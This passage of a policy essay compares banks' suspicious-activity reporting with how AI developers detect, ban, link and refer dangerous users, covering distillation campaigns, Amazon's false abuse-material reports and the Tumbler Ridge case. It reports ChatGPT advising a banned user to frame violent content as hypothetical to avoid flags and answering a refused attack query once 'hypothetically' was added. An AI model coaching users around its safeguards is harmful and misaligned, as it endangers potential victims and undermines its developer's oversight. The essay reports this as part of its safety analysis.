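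Launderers also benefit from spreading their money across firms because each firm sees only part of what a customer does. The Dutch banks tried to solve this problem by pooling their payment data. In the United States, a more modest arrangement under section 314(b) of the Patriot Act lets registered financial institutions share information to identify money laundering or terrorist activity, so a bank puzzled by a transfer can ask the bank that sent it.

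In fiscal 2025, more than 7,200 institutions were on the register, and about 1,690 of them mentioned such sharing in suspicious activity reports. Those reports numbered over 65,480, or about 1.4% of the total. These figures leave out conversations in which one bank reassured another and neither filed a report, which may be some of the most valuable ones. Still, more than three quarters of the registered institutions apparently filed no report that mentioned sharing. Sharing is voluntary, and a bank that spends time answering another bank's questions gets little in return. If a bank would rather file a report than ask another bank a question, the police have to piece the information together instead.

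### AI users who come back

Users of AI models adapt in similar ways. They return after a ban, spread their work over many accounts, or use several companies' models.

The largest known example involves distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so many accounts may have looked ordinary on their own. Anthropic told The Hacker News (2026) that new accounts replaced banned ones, and that one reselling service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic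 to that model within 24 hours.

These were well-funded companies, so we can infer little from them about what a lone stalker would do. OpenAI's cases involve smaller groups. Its threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes the return of an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. In another case, OpenAI attributed several accounts that were developing malware to a single Russian-speaking operator. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model, and observes that threat activity is seldom confined to one platform.

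People who try to avoid detection may become easier to detect, an argument also made for the structuring law. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts behind an online campaign critical of the United States. The operators asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports, which revealed how they were thinking about their security.

These reports are good evidence that people adapt, but they can't reliably show how common this is because they only describe people whom the developer caught. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted over 40 networks since early 2024, but nobody knows how many others returned unnoticed. A developer can only count the returning users it recognises, so its count will fall if it gets worse at recognising them.

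A banned user can also switch to a developer that monitors less, or run a freely downloadable model that no company watches. The ban still deprives users who only wanted the strongest model's help, but a weaker chatbot may do just as well for someone who is planning an attack and mostly wants someone to talk to. The developer that banned them then loses its chance to notice that the plan is becoming more serious.

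### Judging accounts over time and linking them

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, argue that checks on single prompts miss misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests, and that developers should judge a user's requests together. Banks do something similar when they add up a customer's cash transactions for the day. Judging requests together affects honest users however developers build the classifiers.

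The longer a developer monitors an honest user, the more likely it is to flag them by mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, and an honest user has 1,000 conversations a year. If the errors are random, there is a 63% chance that the classifier will flag this user at least once. A developer that investigates everyone with an alert would therefore investigate most of its heavy users. If it waits for five alerts, it would investigate only about 0.4% of these users, but that is still about 36,000 people out of 10 million. The errors probably aren't random either, since someone who writes crime novels could trigger five alerts in a week. An account's history is therefore most useful if somebody reads it as a whole, because a reviewer could quickly see that the alerts all came from work on the same novel.

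That kind of review reduces users' privacy. The developer has to keep conversations for longer, and the reviewer may read months of someone's messages about their health and marriage to interpret one remark about a gun.

Judging accounts over time doesn't help if a banned user opens a new one, as the attacker in the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, did. Developers therefore try to link accounts that belong to the same person or group. They can look for similar behaviour or ask for proof of identity. Anthropic has said it is strengthening its account checks. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return, but they also exclude people without documents and put off those with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a woman asking how to leave a violent husband. Links based on behaviour or a shared internet connection can also be wrong, so a student may lose an account because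 of something a flatmate did.

### Sharing signals between companies

OpenAI passed indicators to industry partners and the authorities after banning a scam network that appeared to operate from Cambodia. Anthropic also shares information about distillation with other AI developers. Such sharing can help with users who move between companies, much as section 314(b) helps with customers who move between banks. But section 314(b) specifies who may share information and for what purpose, while OpenAI has said more loosely that it shares its findings where appropriate.

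Users lose little privacy when companies share technical signs of fake accounts, but much more when they share names attached to conversations. Sharing bans can also spread mistakes. Suppose five developers each wrongly ban one honest user in 10,000. If they don't share bans and their errors are independent, hardly any honest user will lose access to all five. If each automatically copies the others' bans, an honest person who uses all five has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing access to all of them. Companies can avoid most of this by treating a shared signal as a reason to investigate, then deciding for themselves what to do about the account.

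Competition law is another concern, because an agreement among rival developers to refuse a customer can raise legal questions even if their motives are good. Distillation makes this especially awkward because the suspected accounts belong to competitors. Sharing evidence of fake accounts seems much easier to defend than agreeing on whom to exclude, but there may be little practical difference if every company responds to the same evidence with a ban.

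### Whether thresholds should be secret

Keeping monitoring thresholds secret, so that people can't use them to avoid detection, probably works best against those who get only one try. An operator with 20,000 accounts can learn a good deal about a hidden threshold by seeing which accounts survive, so secrecy may protect less against professionals than one would hope. It also makes mistakes harder for ordinary people to contest, because an honest user with one account learns nothing except that it is gone.

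The structuring seizures show how this can go wrong. The review teams' written procedures promoted "quick hit" seizures, in which agents took the money early and negotiated a settlement. TIGTA had to black out the relevant passage in its published audit, so shopkeepers still can't read the instructions under which agents took their money. TIGTA also complained that the IRS had at first improperly withheld or redacted much of the information TIGTA requested.

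But TIGTA eventually saw enough to count the cases, and the public learned that 91% involved legal money without learning how review teams choose their targets. AI developers could likewise keep exact thresholds secret while publishing how many accounts they ban, how many appeals succeed and how many users they refer to the police. An outside auditor with access to the thresholds could check a random sample of decisions, including conversations that raised no alert. Developers could also tell a banned user which policy they think the user broke, and roughly when. This would give a persistent abuser a small hint, but an honest novelist would otherwise not know what to explain.

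## Amazon's 1.1 million reports from AI training data

AI developers usually decide for themselves whether to tell the police about a dangerous user. Child sexual abuse material is the exception, because American law requires them to report it, much as it requires banks to report suspicious transactions. In 2025, Amazon filed about 1.1 million such reports on images and videos it had gathered to train AI models. When people at the company later reviewed the reports, they found 99.6% were false.

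### What the law requires

These reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. NCMEC is a nonprofit funded mostly by the government. For each report, it tries to work out where the offender or the child is and passes the report to the police there.

The duty applies to social networks, cloud storage firms, AI companies and other online services once they have "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence. A court can fine a company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report. The maximum fine for a company with at least 100 million monthly users is $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for later ones, and the limits are somewhat lower for smaller companies. The statute sets no penalty for reporting too much. It also doesn't specify what a report must contain, so a company can comply by filing a report that nobody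 can use. Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, raised the lack of content requirements in a letter to NCMEC.

US law deliberately doesn't require companies to look for abuse material, as Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. The Constitution restricts searches by the government, and a company that searched on the government's orders could count as its agent, and a court might then throw out the evidence. Scanning is therefore voluntary, and some companies do far more of it than others. In 2023, Facebook filed 17.8 million reports and Apple filed 267.

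This makes over-reporting hard to punish. A company facing fines for false reports could avoid them by scanning less, and if it didn't scan at all, it would have almost nothing to report.

### How a loose match produces false reports

Scanning software usually looks for copies of images that someone has already identified as abuse. It computes a hash, a short string of numbers, from each file and checks whether that hash is on a list of hashes of known material. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list that NCMEC shares with companies. The list had more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025.

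Changing a single pixel completely changes an exact hash, so an offender can escape detection by cropping a picture. Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, solve this by giving similar images similar hashes. The software treats two images as a match if their hashes differ by less than a threshold. A looser threshold catches more edited copies, but also more unrelated pictures that happen to have a similar pattern of light and dark.

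The number of comparisons makes this much worse. Suppose that, at a strict threshold, two unrelated images have a one in 10 trillion chance of matching. An image compared with 10 million hashes then has about a one in a million chance of matching at least one, so a scan of a billion harmless images produces about 1,000 false matches. If a looser threshold makes each accidental match 1,000 times more likely, the same scan produces about a million.

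Amazon scanned billions of files from the public web. Assuming it scanned at least two billion, it wrongly flagged at most about one harmless file in 1,800. But at most about two files in a million were confirmed abuse images, so only 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reports were correct.

### Two misreadings of the same reports

In July 2025, the New York Times reported that the CyberTipline had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. About 380,000 of them came from Amazon. The headline said that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet. The next day, the newspaper added a correction saying that the total also included attempts to create such images. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that even the corrected description did not match what Amazon had reported.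 The press release for a Senate bill on AI and child safety later cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

Bloomberg found in January 2026 that nearly all of the reports came from an automatic scan of training data. The Star in Malaysia published the story as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. Amazon said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated images and that its tool had compared files with a database of known abuse material involving real victims. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the reports "inactionable" because they gave almost no information about where the files came from. Amazon also said it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced a high percentage of false positives.

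It was easy to conclude that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of photographs of real victims, plus some errors. Even Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher and an expert, did so at first. Her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* described all 380,000 reports as matches to known material, and she addressed the false positives only in an update the next day.

Amazon (2026) made a full correction in a letter to Grassley dated 22 April, which gave the results of its review and said it had retracted the 1,093,671 false reports. The word "known" had described what the software was looking for, but in 99.6% of cases it had found something else. The supposed flood of AI-generated abuse images therefore consisted mostly of pictures and videos that showed no child abuse.

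This figure comes from Amazon's own reviewers, and NCMEC could not have checked it from the original reports. There is little reason to doubt it, because a 99.6% error rate is embarrassing for Amazon, although having fewer real matches also makes its training data look cleaner. NCMEC's analysts might have classed a few borderline images differently.

### Deleting a file and reporting it

Amazon had good reason to use a loose threshold when removing files from its training data. Deleting a million harmless files out of billions makes almost no difference to a model, whereas training on abuse images could help the model produce more of them.

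Amazon's mistake was to report everything that the scan removed. Wrongly deleting a file does Amazon almost no harm, but a false report creates work for NCMEC and can end up in national statistics. Amazon could still have deleted every match but had someone check each one before reporting it. At 30 seconds per file, the checks would have taken about 9,200 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people. Viewing abuse images is distressing, but the reviewers would have seen few of them, because only about a dozen of the 3,000 matches a day were real.

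It is unclear whether this was defensive reporting. Amazon told Bloomberg that it believed it had over-reported to avoid missing something, which could reflect concern for victims as easily as fear of blame. The law also requires companies to report apparent abuse material whether or not the report will help anyone, and Amazon may not have known how few of its matches were real until it reviewed them. But it chose a threshold that it knew would produce many false positives, and it apparently didn't warn NCMEC, which says it learned about them only about a week before the Bloomberg story. Each automated report also cost Amazon almost nothing, and Takáts's model would predict too many reports under that condition.

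NCMEC's other complaint was that the reports contained neither the file nor its hash. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises a letter in which NCMEC said that none of the 1.1 million reports was actionable. According to NCMEC, an Amazon representative said the company had designed its systems not to collect or keep information about the content or the user.

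Amazon could hardly have named a suspect, because an image scraped from the public web isn't linked to a customer account. Its photo storage service, which does have accounts, reported 21,437 images from 3,069 of them in 2025. But the web address of an image is useful even without a suspect, because NCMEC can ask the website to remove the image. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 such notices in 2025, and the images or videos came down after 2.6 days on average. In January 2026, Amazon said it did not have the data for an actionable report. By April it had given NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed images where it could find them, so at least some of this information had been recoverable.

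The worst consequence may therefore have been the failure to act on the 4,376 correct reports. Some of the reported images could have stayed online for a year or more after Amazon's software flagged them. The false reports probably took up less police time than so many reports normally would, because they made up only about 5% of the CyberTipline's total and contained nothing to investigate.

Amazon has since changed its process. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) says people now confirm each match found in data from the public web before Amazon reports it, and that reports include the file, its name and its web address. The committee credits Grassley's inquiry, which began in April. But NCMEC had noticed significant improvements in the early months of 2026, so the bad publicity in January may have mattered at least as much.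 Amazon says new filters have substantially reduced its false-positive rate but gives no figure.

### A form with one box for AI

Pfefferkorn blames much of the confusion on the form that companies use, which has a single box labelled "Generative AI". Companies tick it when a user generates an abuse image, but also when a user types a request for one or uploads an existing one to an AI tool, or when a scan finds a match in training data. These reports look alike unless the company explains what it found in a free-text field, which it may not do when software files thousands of reports a day. Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC for more specific options, and noted that NCMEC had known about the ambiguity for at least a year.

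NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year project to allow clearer and more detailed reports. It added that companies decide what to put in a report, and that Amazon had chosen to give almost no detail.

Both have a point. A separate box for training data would have prevented the first misreading, that Amazon was reporting AI-generated images, but not the second, because it wouldn't show whether a match was correct. A required field for how closely the file matched might have helped, because a long run of weak matches would have given NCMEC a reason to ask questions. Pfefferkorn pointed out that the automated form has no specific field even for a perceptual hash.

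Companies also fail to tick the box when they should. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports that NCMEC staff classed more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. Companies had marked just over 11,000, although the box had been on the form since October 2023. Because companies made both kinds of error, the box was a poor measure of how much AI-generated material there was.

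NCMEC counted 21.3 million reports in 2025, of which 1.5 million had some link to generative AI. It breaks down the AI-linked reports as follows.

| AI-linked reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no text prompt in the report | over 145,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | over 133,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed prompts to try to generate abuse material | over 30,000 |
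| Material that companies said they found in training data (excluding Amazon's reports) | over 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

The total of 1.5 million still includes the reports that Amazon retracted, so most of the apparent 22-fold increase from 67,000 in 2024 is not real.

But discounting Amazon's reports can lead readers to underestimate how often offenders use AI. In January, McNulty said that AI-related reports from other companies had come in "really, really small volumes", and Pfefferkorn took this as good news about AI-generated material. McNulty may have meant only reports from training data. NCMEC's later figures include more than 182,000 reports about offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI abuse material. Most of these involved altering or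 otherwise using an existing abuse file, which is a serious offence against the child in it even if the user never generated an image from scratch.

### What the counts show about OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI filed about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, according to the New York Times, and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, a rise of nearly 70%. More users, better detection, more abuse or a looser threshold for reporting could each explain the rise. OpenAI's page does not give the number of reports that were correct or that led to anything.

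Amazon's case is no reason to assume that OpenAI's reports are bad. A report about someone using a chatbot can include account details that a scraped image lacks. NCMEC also publishes a list of companies whose 2025 reports, more than half the time, had too little information to show where the offence took place. The list includes Amazon's AI division, xAI and Character Technologies, but not OpenAI. That suggests most of OpenAI's reports included usable location data, though it doesn't show that the reports were accurate.

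xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, filed over 135,000 reports in 2025. More than 90% of them were originally inactionable because they said so little about the user. NCMEC raised the problem with xAI's staff and then with its sister company X Corp., after which xAI resubmitted all its past reports with better information. It could do this because it still had the users' details. By June 2026, it had filed another 127,000 reports that year, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*, and was rebuilding its software to include names, email addresses and phone numbers.

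The number of reports a company files is therefore a poor measure of its diligence or of the amount of abuse on its service. Companies have a reason to scan less if journalists and politicians treat a high count as a scandal, and a reason to file anything that might qualify if a high count is taken as a sign of commitment.

### How police choose which reports to investigate

Even accurate reports can overwhelm the police. Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people for their 2024 study, including police officers, prosecutors, NCMEC staff and employees of online companies. They found that police struggled with the number of reports and also with telling which ones were most important. An officer may have two reports that each describe someone uploading one abuse image. One investigation leads nowhere, while the other finds that the uploader is abusing a child, and the officer can't tell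 from the reports which is which.

Many officers start with reports about people whose names they recognise, such as registered sex offenders, or people in positions of trust, such as teachers. This is reasonable but unreliable. One investigation that began with a single uploaded image led to the arrest of five people, including a man who was selling his son for abuse. An officer told the researchers that many big cases had come from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating.

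Estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest in the United States range from 5% to 7.6%. That is high compared with banking, where the median bank in the 2018 survey said only 4% of its reports led to an inquiry, let alone an arrest. One officer estimated 3.8% of the reports his state received in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to contact with a child whom someone was blackmailing over sexual images. Because children's safety is at stake, a police force might well accept many useless reports if it could get through them.

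Police can see the evidence in a report sooner if a company employee has already viewed the file. Under a 2021 appeals court ruling, the authorities need a warrant to open a reported file that nobody at the company has viewed. Other appeals courts disagree, but many officers get a warrant anyway to protect the case. Automating reports saves a company's staff a few seconds per file but may leave police with a warrant application for each. Having an employee view files first also lets the company remove false matches.

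The same constitutional rules make it harder for companies to learn what the police need. NCMEC hesitates to put advice in writing, because a company that follows its instructions might count as an agent of the government. An employee of a company that was fairly new to the CyberTipline told the researchers that it was "best to over-report", then asked them if that was right. The researchers suggest that a different nonprofit should publish a list of the most useful details to include in a report. Amazon also helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, but NCMEC still criticised it in public.

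Companies can also mark a report as high priority. Several officers said that they stop their other work when such a report arrives, but in some cases find that the offender is in West Africa and beyond their reach. They suspect that companies use the label to shift the blame to the police if the victim comes to harm. The officers may be wrong about the motive, because children in these cases have killed themselves and someone should contact victims quickly. But if they are right, using the label this way is an especially harmful form of defensive reporting, since it interrupts work on other cases.

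Since the study, the REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, has required companies to keep reported material for a year instead of 90 days, so it is less likely to be gone by the time police get to a case. The law also extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) says that online platforms' reports of trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC considers the new figures a more realistic picture of the crime, but they don't show how many of the additional reports were useful.

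Total reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 21.3 million in 2025. In a letter to Grassley, Meta (2026) attributes much of the 2024 drop to its decision to group copies of the same viral image or meme into one report. As when the Dutch bank combined its reports, grouping reduced the number of reports without reducing the information provided. This time it also spared officers from closing thousands of near-identical cases.

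In September 2025, Meta and NCMEC also introduced a lower-priority category for sexual conversations without aggravating factors. NCMEC was supposed to keep these reports away from the regional task forces that investigate crimes against children. According to Meta, a coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway until January 2026, and fixing it cut the number of reports the task forces received about matters other than abuse images by about 45%. Meta has a motive to blame NCMEC, which had just criticised its reporting. If Meta's figure is right, the task forces had been receiving almost twice as many of these reports as they should have.

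## OpenAI's police referrals before and after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The duty to report child sexual abuse material doesn't cover users who seem likely to kill someone. So in June 2025, OpenAI had to decide for itself whether to report a ChatGPT user in Canada. It banned her but didn't refer her to the police. On 10 February 2026, the user, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, then herself.

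OpenAI has since faced dozens of lawsuits for not reporting the shooter to police, and the Canadian government has proposed guidelines on when AI companies should call the police. Developers are starting to face pressure to report similar to that on banks, although the number of referrals is still tiny.

### What OpenAI admits and what the lawsuits allege

OpenAI described these events in a letter to Canadian ministers from its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026). An automated system detected the account, and staff then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her, but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that would have justified a referral. The public learned of this ten days after the shooting from news reports such as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

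OpenAI also admits that the user opened a second account. The company has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the shooter's name became public. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for the company's failure to alert the police (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

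About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the flagged posts, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*. Mother Jones (2026) reports that staff debated whether to notify the police, and that company leaders decided the case fell short of the threshold.

The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The newer complaints allege that the team in charge of public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint makes this allegation "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they don't yet have direct evidence. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane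 took part in the decision, and said that political and public relations factors play no role. Bond does not quote Kwon denying that the investigators had recommended a referral.

The right fix depends on who made the decision. If reviewers honestly applied a strict rule, OpenAI needed a looser one. But if executives overruled the reviewers to protect the company's image, a looser rule would achieve little, because they could do so again.

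The public knew little about what the shooter had written until late September, when Mark Follman of Mother Jones described large parts of her two ChatGPT accounts. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), the shooter used the second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first. The chatbot explained why OpenAI's system had flagged her and reportedly advised her to present violent content as fictional or hypothetical so that it would "never get flagged again." ChatGPT later refused a request about an attack on a college campus, then answered it once she added the word "hypothetically".

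Follman has asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second account, but has not received an answer. If they never flagged it, a looser referral rule would not have helped in the last months before the attack, because reviewers can only refer cases they see.

British Columbia argues in its own lawsuit that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the shooting. That may be true, but nobody can know what officers would have done in June about an attack that came in February. They might have found weapons, or they might have talked briefly at the front door and left. OpenAI seems likely to raise this point. In its court filings, it names local policing, mental-health treatment and firearms regulation among the issues in the case (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

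### A looser test for referrals

According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's older rule let reviewers report a user to the police if they judged that the user posed an imminent threat to others. O'Leary's letter implies that reviewers used to look in a conversation for the target, means and timing of the planned violence. The criteria are now "more flexible", because a dangerous user may not mention all three. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police.

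OpenAI began revising the criteria several months before the letter, and so apparently before the shooting. It could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned under the old ones. O'Leary does not say whether anyone did this, but no referral of the shooter resulted. Rechecking only the cases that investigators had already discussed would have taken fairly little work.

A hypothetical example shows how a looser test affects errors. Suppose reviewers see 10,020 users who write about violence, 20 of whom are planning an attack. Each of the three details appears in the chats of 60% of the dangerous users and 10% of the harmless ones, independently of the others.

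| Invented example | Dangerous users referred (of 20) | Harmless users referred (of 10,000) | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three details required | 4 | 10 | about 30% |
| Any two are enough | 13 | 280 | about 4% |

The looser rule identifies about nine more dangerous users but also refers 270 more harmless ones, or roughly 30 for each additional dangerous user. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on what the police do with a referral. Phoning or quietly visiting 30 people seems worth it to stop a school shooting. Thirty armed raids could get somebody killed and would be much harder to justify.

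OpenAI doesn't just count details, and assuming independence makes the strict rule look better than it is. A novelist may give a character a target, a weapon and a date because the plot needs them, and someone planning an attack may mention only one of these. How explicit a user is may therefore be a poor guide to how dangerous they are, which is a good reason to let experts read the whole conversation.

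OpenAI still describes its test for police referrals as an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The attack came eight months after OpenAI flagged the account, so the reviewers may well have been right in June 2025 that nothing was imminent. If the same account would qualify today, either "imminent" now covers dangers that are months away or reviewers would read the same messages differently, and outsiders cannot tell which from the published wording.

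A much looser test could also conflict with privacy law. Van Dort explains that the US Stored Communications Act generally forbids service providers to give customers' data to the authorities, except in emergencies. To use that exception, a provider must believe in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury "requires disclosure without delay". A company would presumably find that harder to claim about someone who might do something next year. Both US and Canadian law permit disclosure in an emergency but don't require it, so OpenAI broke no law in either country by staying silent.

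### Lawsuits over missed cases

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April 2026 for failing to notify the police and for aiding and abetting the shooting. Thirty people who were at the school, including students and teachers, sued on 2 September. Premier David Eby of British Columbia blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed a suit in San Francisco on 21 September. That suit centres on the "failure to notify law enforcement", and OpenAI has refused to give the province the shooter's chats, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

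OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims because it thinks courts in British Columbia should hear them. No court had tested the allegations when the province sued.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, mainly alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe and failed to warn users of its dangers. A company can respond to such claims by changing what its chatbot tells users, without reporting more of them to the police. The pressure to refer more users comes mainly from the Tumbler Ridge cases.

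In these cases, AI developers do face the same imbalance of penalties as banks. A developer that misses an attacker can face dozens of lawsuits and have to apologise publicly, while a user it wrongly refers may never learn why the police came. Even if the user finds out, the developer has a strong legal defence if it acted in good faith in an apparent emergency.

The imbalance works differently for AI developers. Bank examiners routinely check closed alerts, so a compliance officer has reason to worry about ordinary cases. A developer mostly has to worry about the very few users who later kill someone, and it can't tell in advance which ones they are. It may respond by referring anyone whose messages would look terrible if a newspaper published them, which is a different group from the users most likely to attack.

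The lawsuits also make it dangerous for a company to overrule an employee who wants to call the police. If the plaintiffs are right that investigators recommended a referral, that recommendation may be the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to refer every case that any reviewer recommends referring. Suppose 12 people review a harmless case, and each has an independent 5% chance of recommending a referral. Under that policy, the company would have a 46% chance of referring the case. The company could also discourage reviewers from writing down their recommendations, but that would be worse because nobody could learn from the record afterwards.

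The suits also depend on what OpenAI knew. If it had never scanned the account, its reviewers would have seen nothing, and it would be much harder to claim that the company failed to notify the police. A small developer might conclude that it is safer not to scan accounts. Large developers probably can't do this, because the public would not forgive them, but the law should avoid giving them a reason to try.

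### Canada's proposed guidelines

In June 2026, the Government of Canada (2026) introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and AI chatbots. Cheng reported that the bill followed public pressure over OpenAI's silence about the shooter. The text published by the Parliament of Canada would require the commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the RCMP, what information it should provide and how.

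The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. This is a much lower bar than OpenAI's, because the danger need not be imminent and the company need only suspect a risk. Many violent fantasies about a former boss might meet it. The commission could still choose narrower circumstances for referral, and it must consider privacy and freedom of expression.

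The guidelines are not legal duties, but companies that break their actual duties under the bill face penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and fines of up to C$20 million or 5% for the most serious offences (DLA Piper, 2026). Companies could defend themselves by showing due diligence, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. Following the guidelines would presumably help them do that, so lawyers may come to treat the guidelines as compulsory. American banks came to treat FinCEN's suggestion that they report continuing suspicious activity every 90 days in much the same way.

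Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* makes a similar objection, that unclear duties and large penalties give AI companies every incentive to play safe. To clarify the duties, the bill has a regulator write the referral criteria. This could reduce defensive reporting if the criteria also described cases that companies should not refer, such as obvious fiction or angry remarks with no sign of planning. The bill doesn't require this, and a regulator that fears blame for the next shooting may leave it out.

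### Whether developers should refer more users

The main argument for a lower threshold is that a missed referral can be much worse than a mistaken one. Most mistaken referrals lead to nothing worse than an unpleasant visit, while the missed one in Tumbler Ridge preceded eight deaths. The police can also check things that a reviewer at OpenAI can't, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened anyone before. A referral that looks weak to OpenAI might therefore look alarming to an officer who knows the family. As with the Dutch financial intelligence unit, the police check is useful because it draws on different information.

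Some critics would take the decision to refer threats to the police away from the companies. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, favours requiring companies to report violent threats. He told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who make money from them. Van Dort proposes a duty modelled on the CyberTipline. Companies would send threats flagged by their algorithms to a tipline, and independent experts would decide which ones to pass to the police. Van Dort also cites a European Union rule that already requires large online platforms to report serious threats to life or safety.

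Independent experts would have less reason than OpenAI to consider the company's reputation. The weakness of Van Dort's plan is that companies would have to report what their algorithms flag. If they did so before any employee had read the conversations, the experts would receive nearly all the false positives. Amazon's 1.1 million reports from training data illustrate the risk. The plan would work much better if companies had to report only cases their own reviewers had escalated.

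Privacy critics object to the monitoring itself. Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots*, compares a chatbot conversation to a search query, an email or a text message because only the user and the company see it. Canada's earlier online harms bill exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for most kinds of harmful content. Those protections followed criticism that a 2021 proposal would encourage over-reporting and surveillance of lawful speech. Geist would start with a law that makes companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, instead urged ministers to bring chatbots under the online harms law immediately.

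Bill C-34 only partly addresses Geist's concerns. It doesn't require companies to search for harmful content, apart from possible rules on blocking uploads of material that sexually victimises a child or revictimises a survivor. But its exemption for private messages covers social media and other online services, not chatbots.

Geist's comparison is persuasive about what users expect. Many people tell a chatbot things they would not tell a friend, and some of them are angry or frightened and need to talk to somebody. If they think that mentioning a violent thought could get them reported to the police, they may keep it to themselves, and then the chatbot can't calm them down or suggest help. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

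There is a fairly strong case for referring more of the users whom investigators have already judged worrying, because these users are few and OpenAI has already read their messages. Flagging more conversations is harder to justify because it exposes many more harmless users to human review. Since the shooting, OpenAI has been under pressure to do both. O'Leary promised ministers that the company would keep strengthening its referral criteria and periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect potential violence.

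OpenAI also has milder options than a police referral. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation with someone who is fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. An unnecessary alert to a parent usually does less harm than an unnecessary police visit, but parental alerts don't help when the user is an adult, or a teenager whose parent is the danger.

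### About two referrals a day

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. That is too few to count as a flood. It averages slightly more than two a day worldwide, whereas American financial firms file about 13,000 suspicious activity reports a day. If each referral took the police ten hours, four or five officers could handle all of them. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it referred at most about one in a million of them that quarter.

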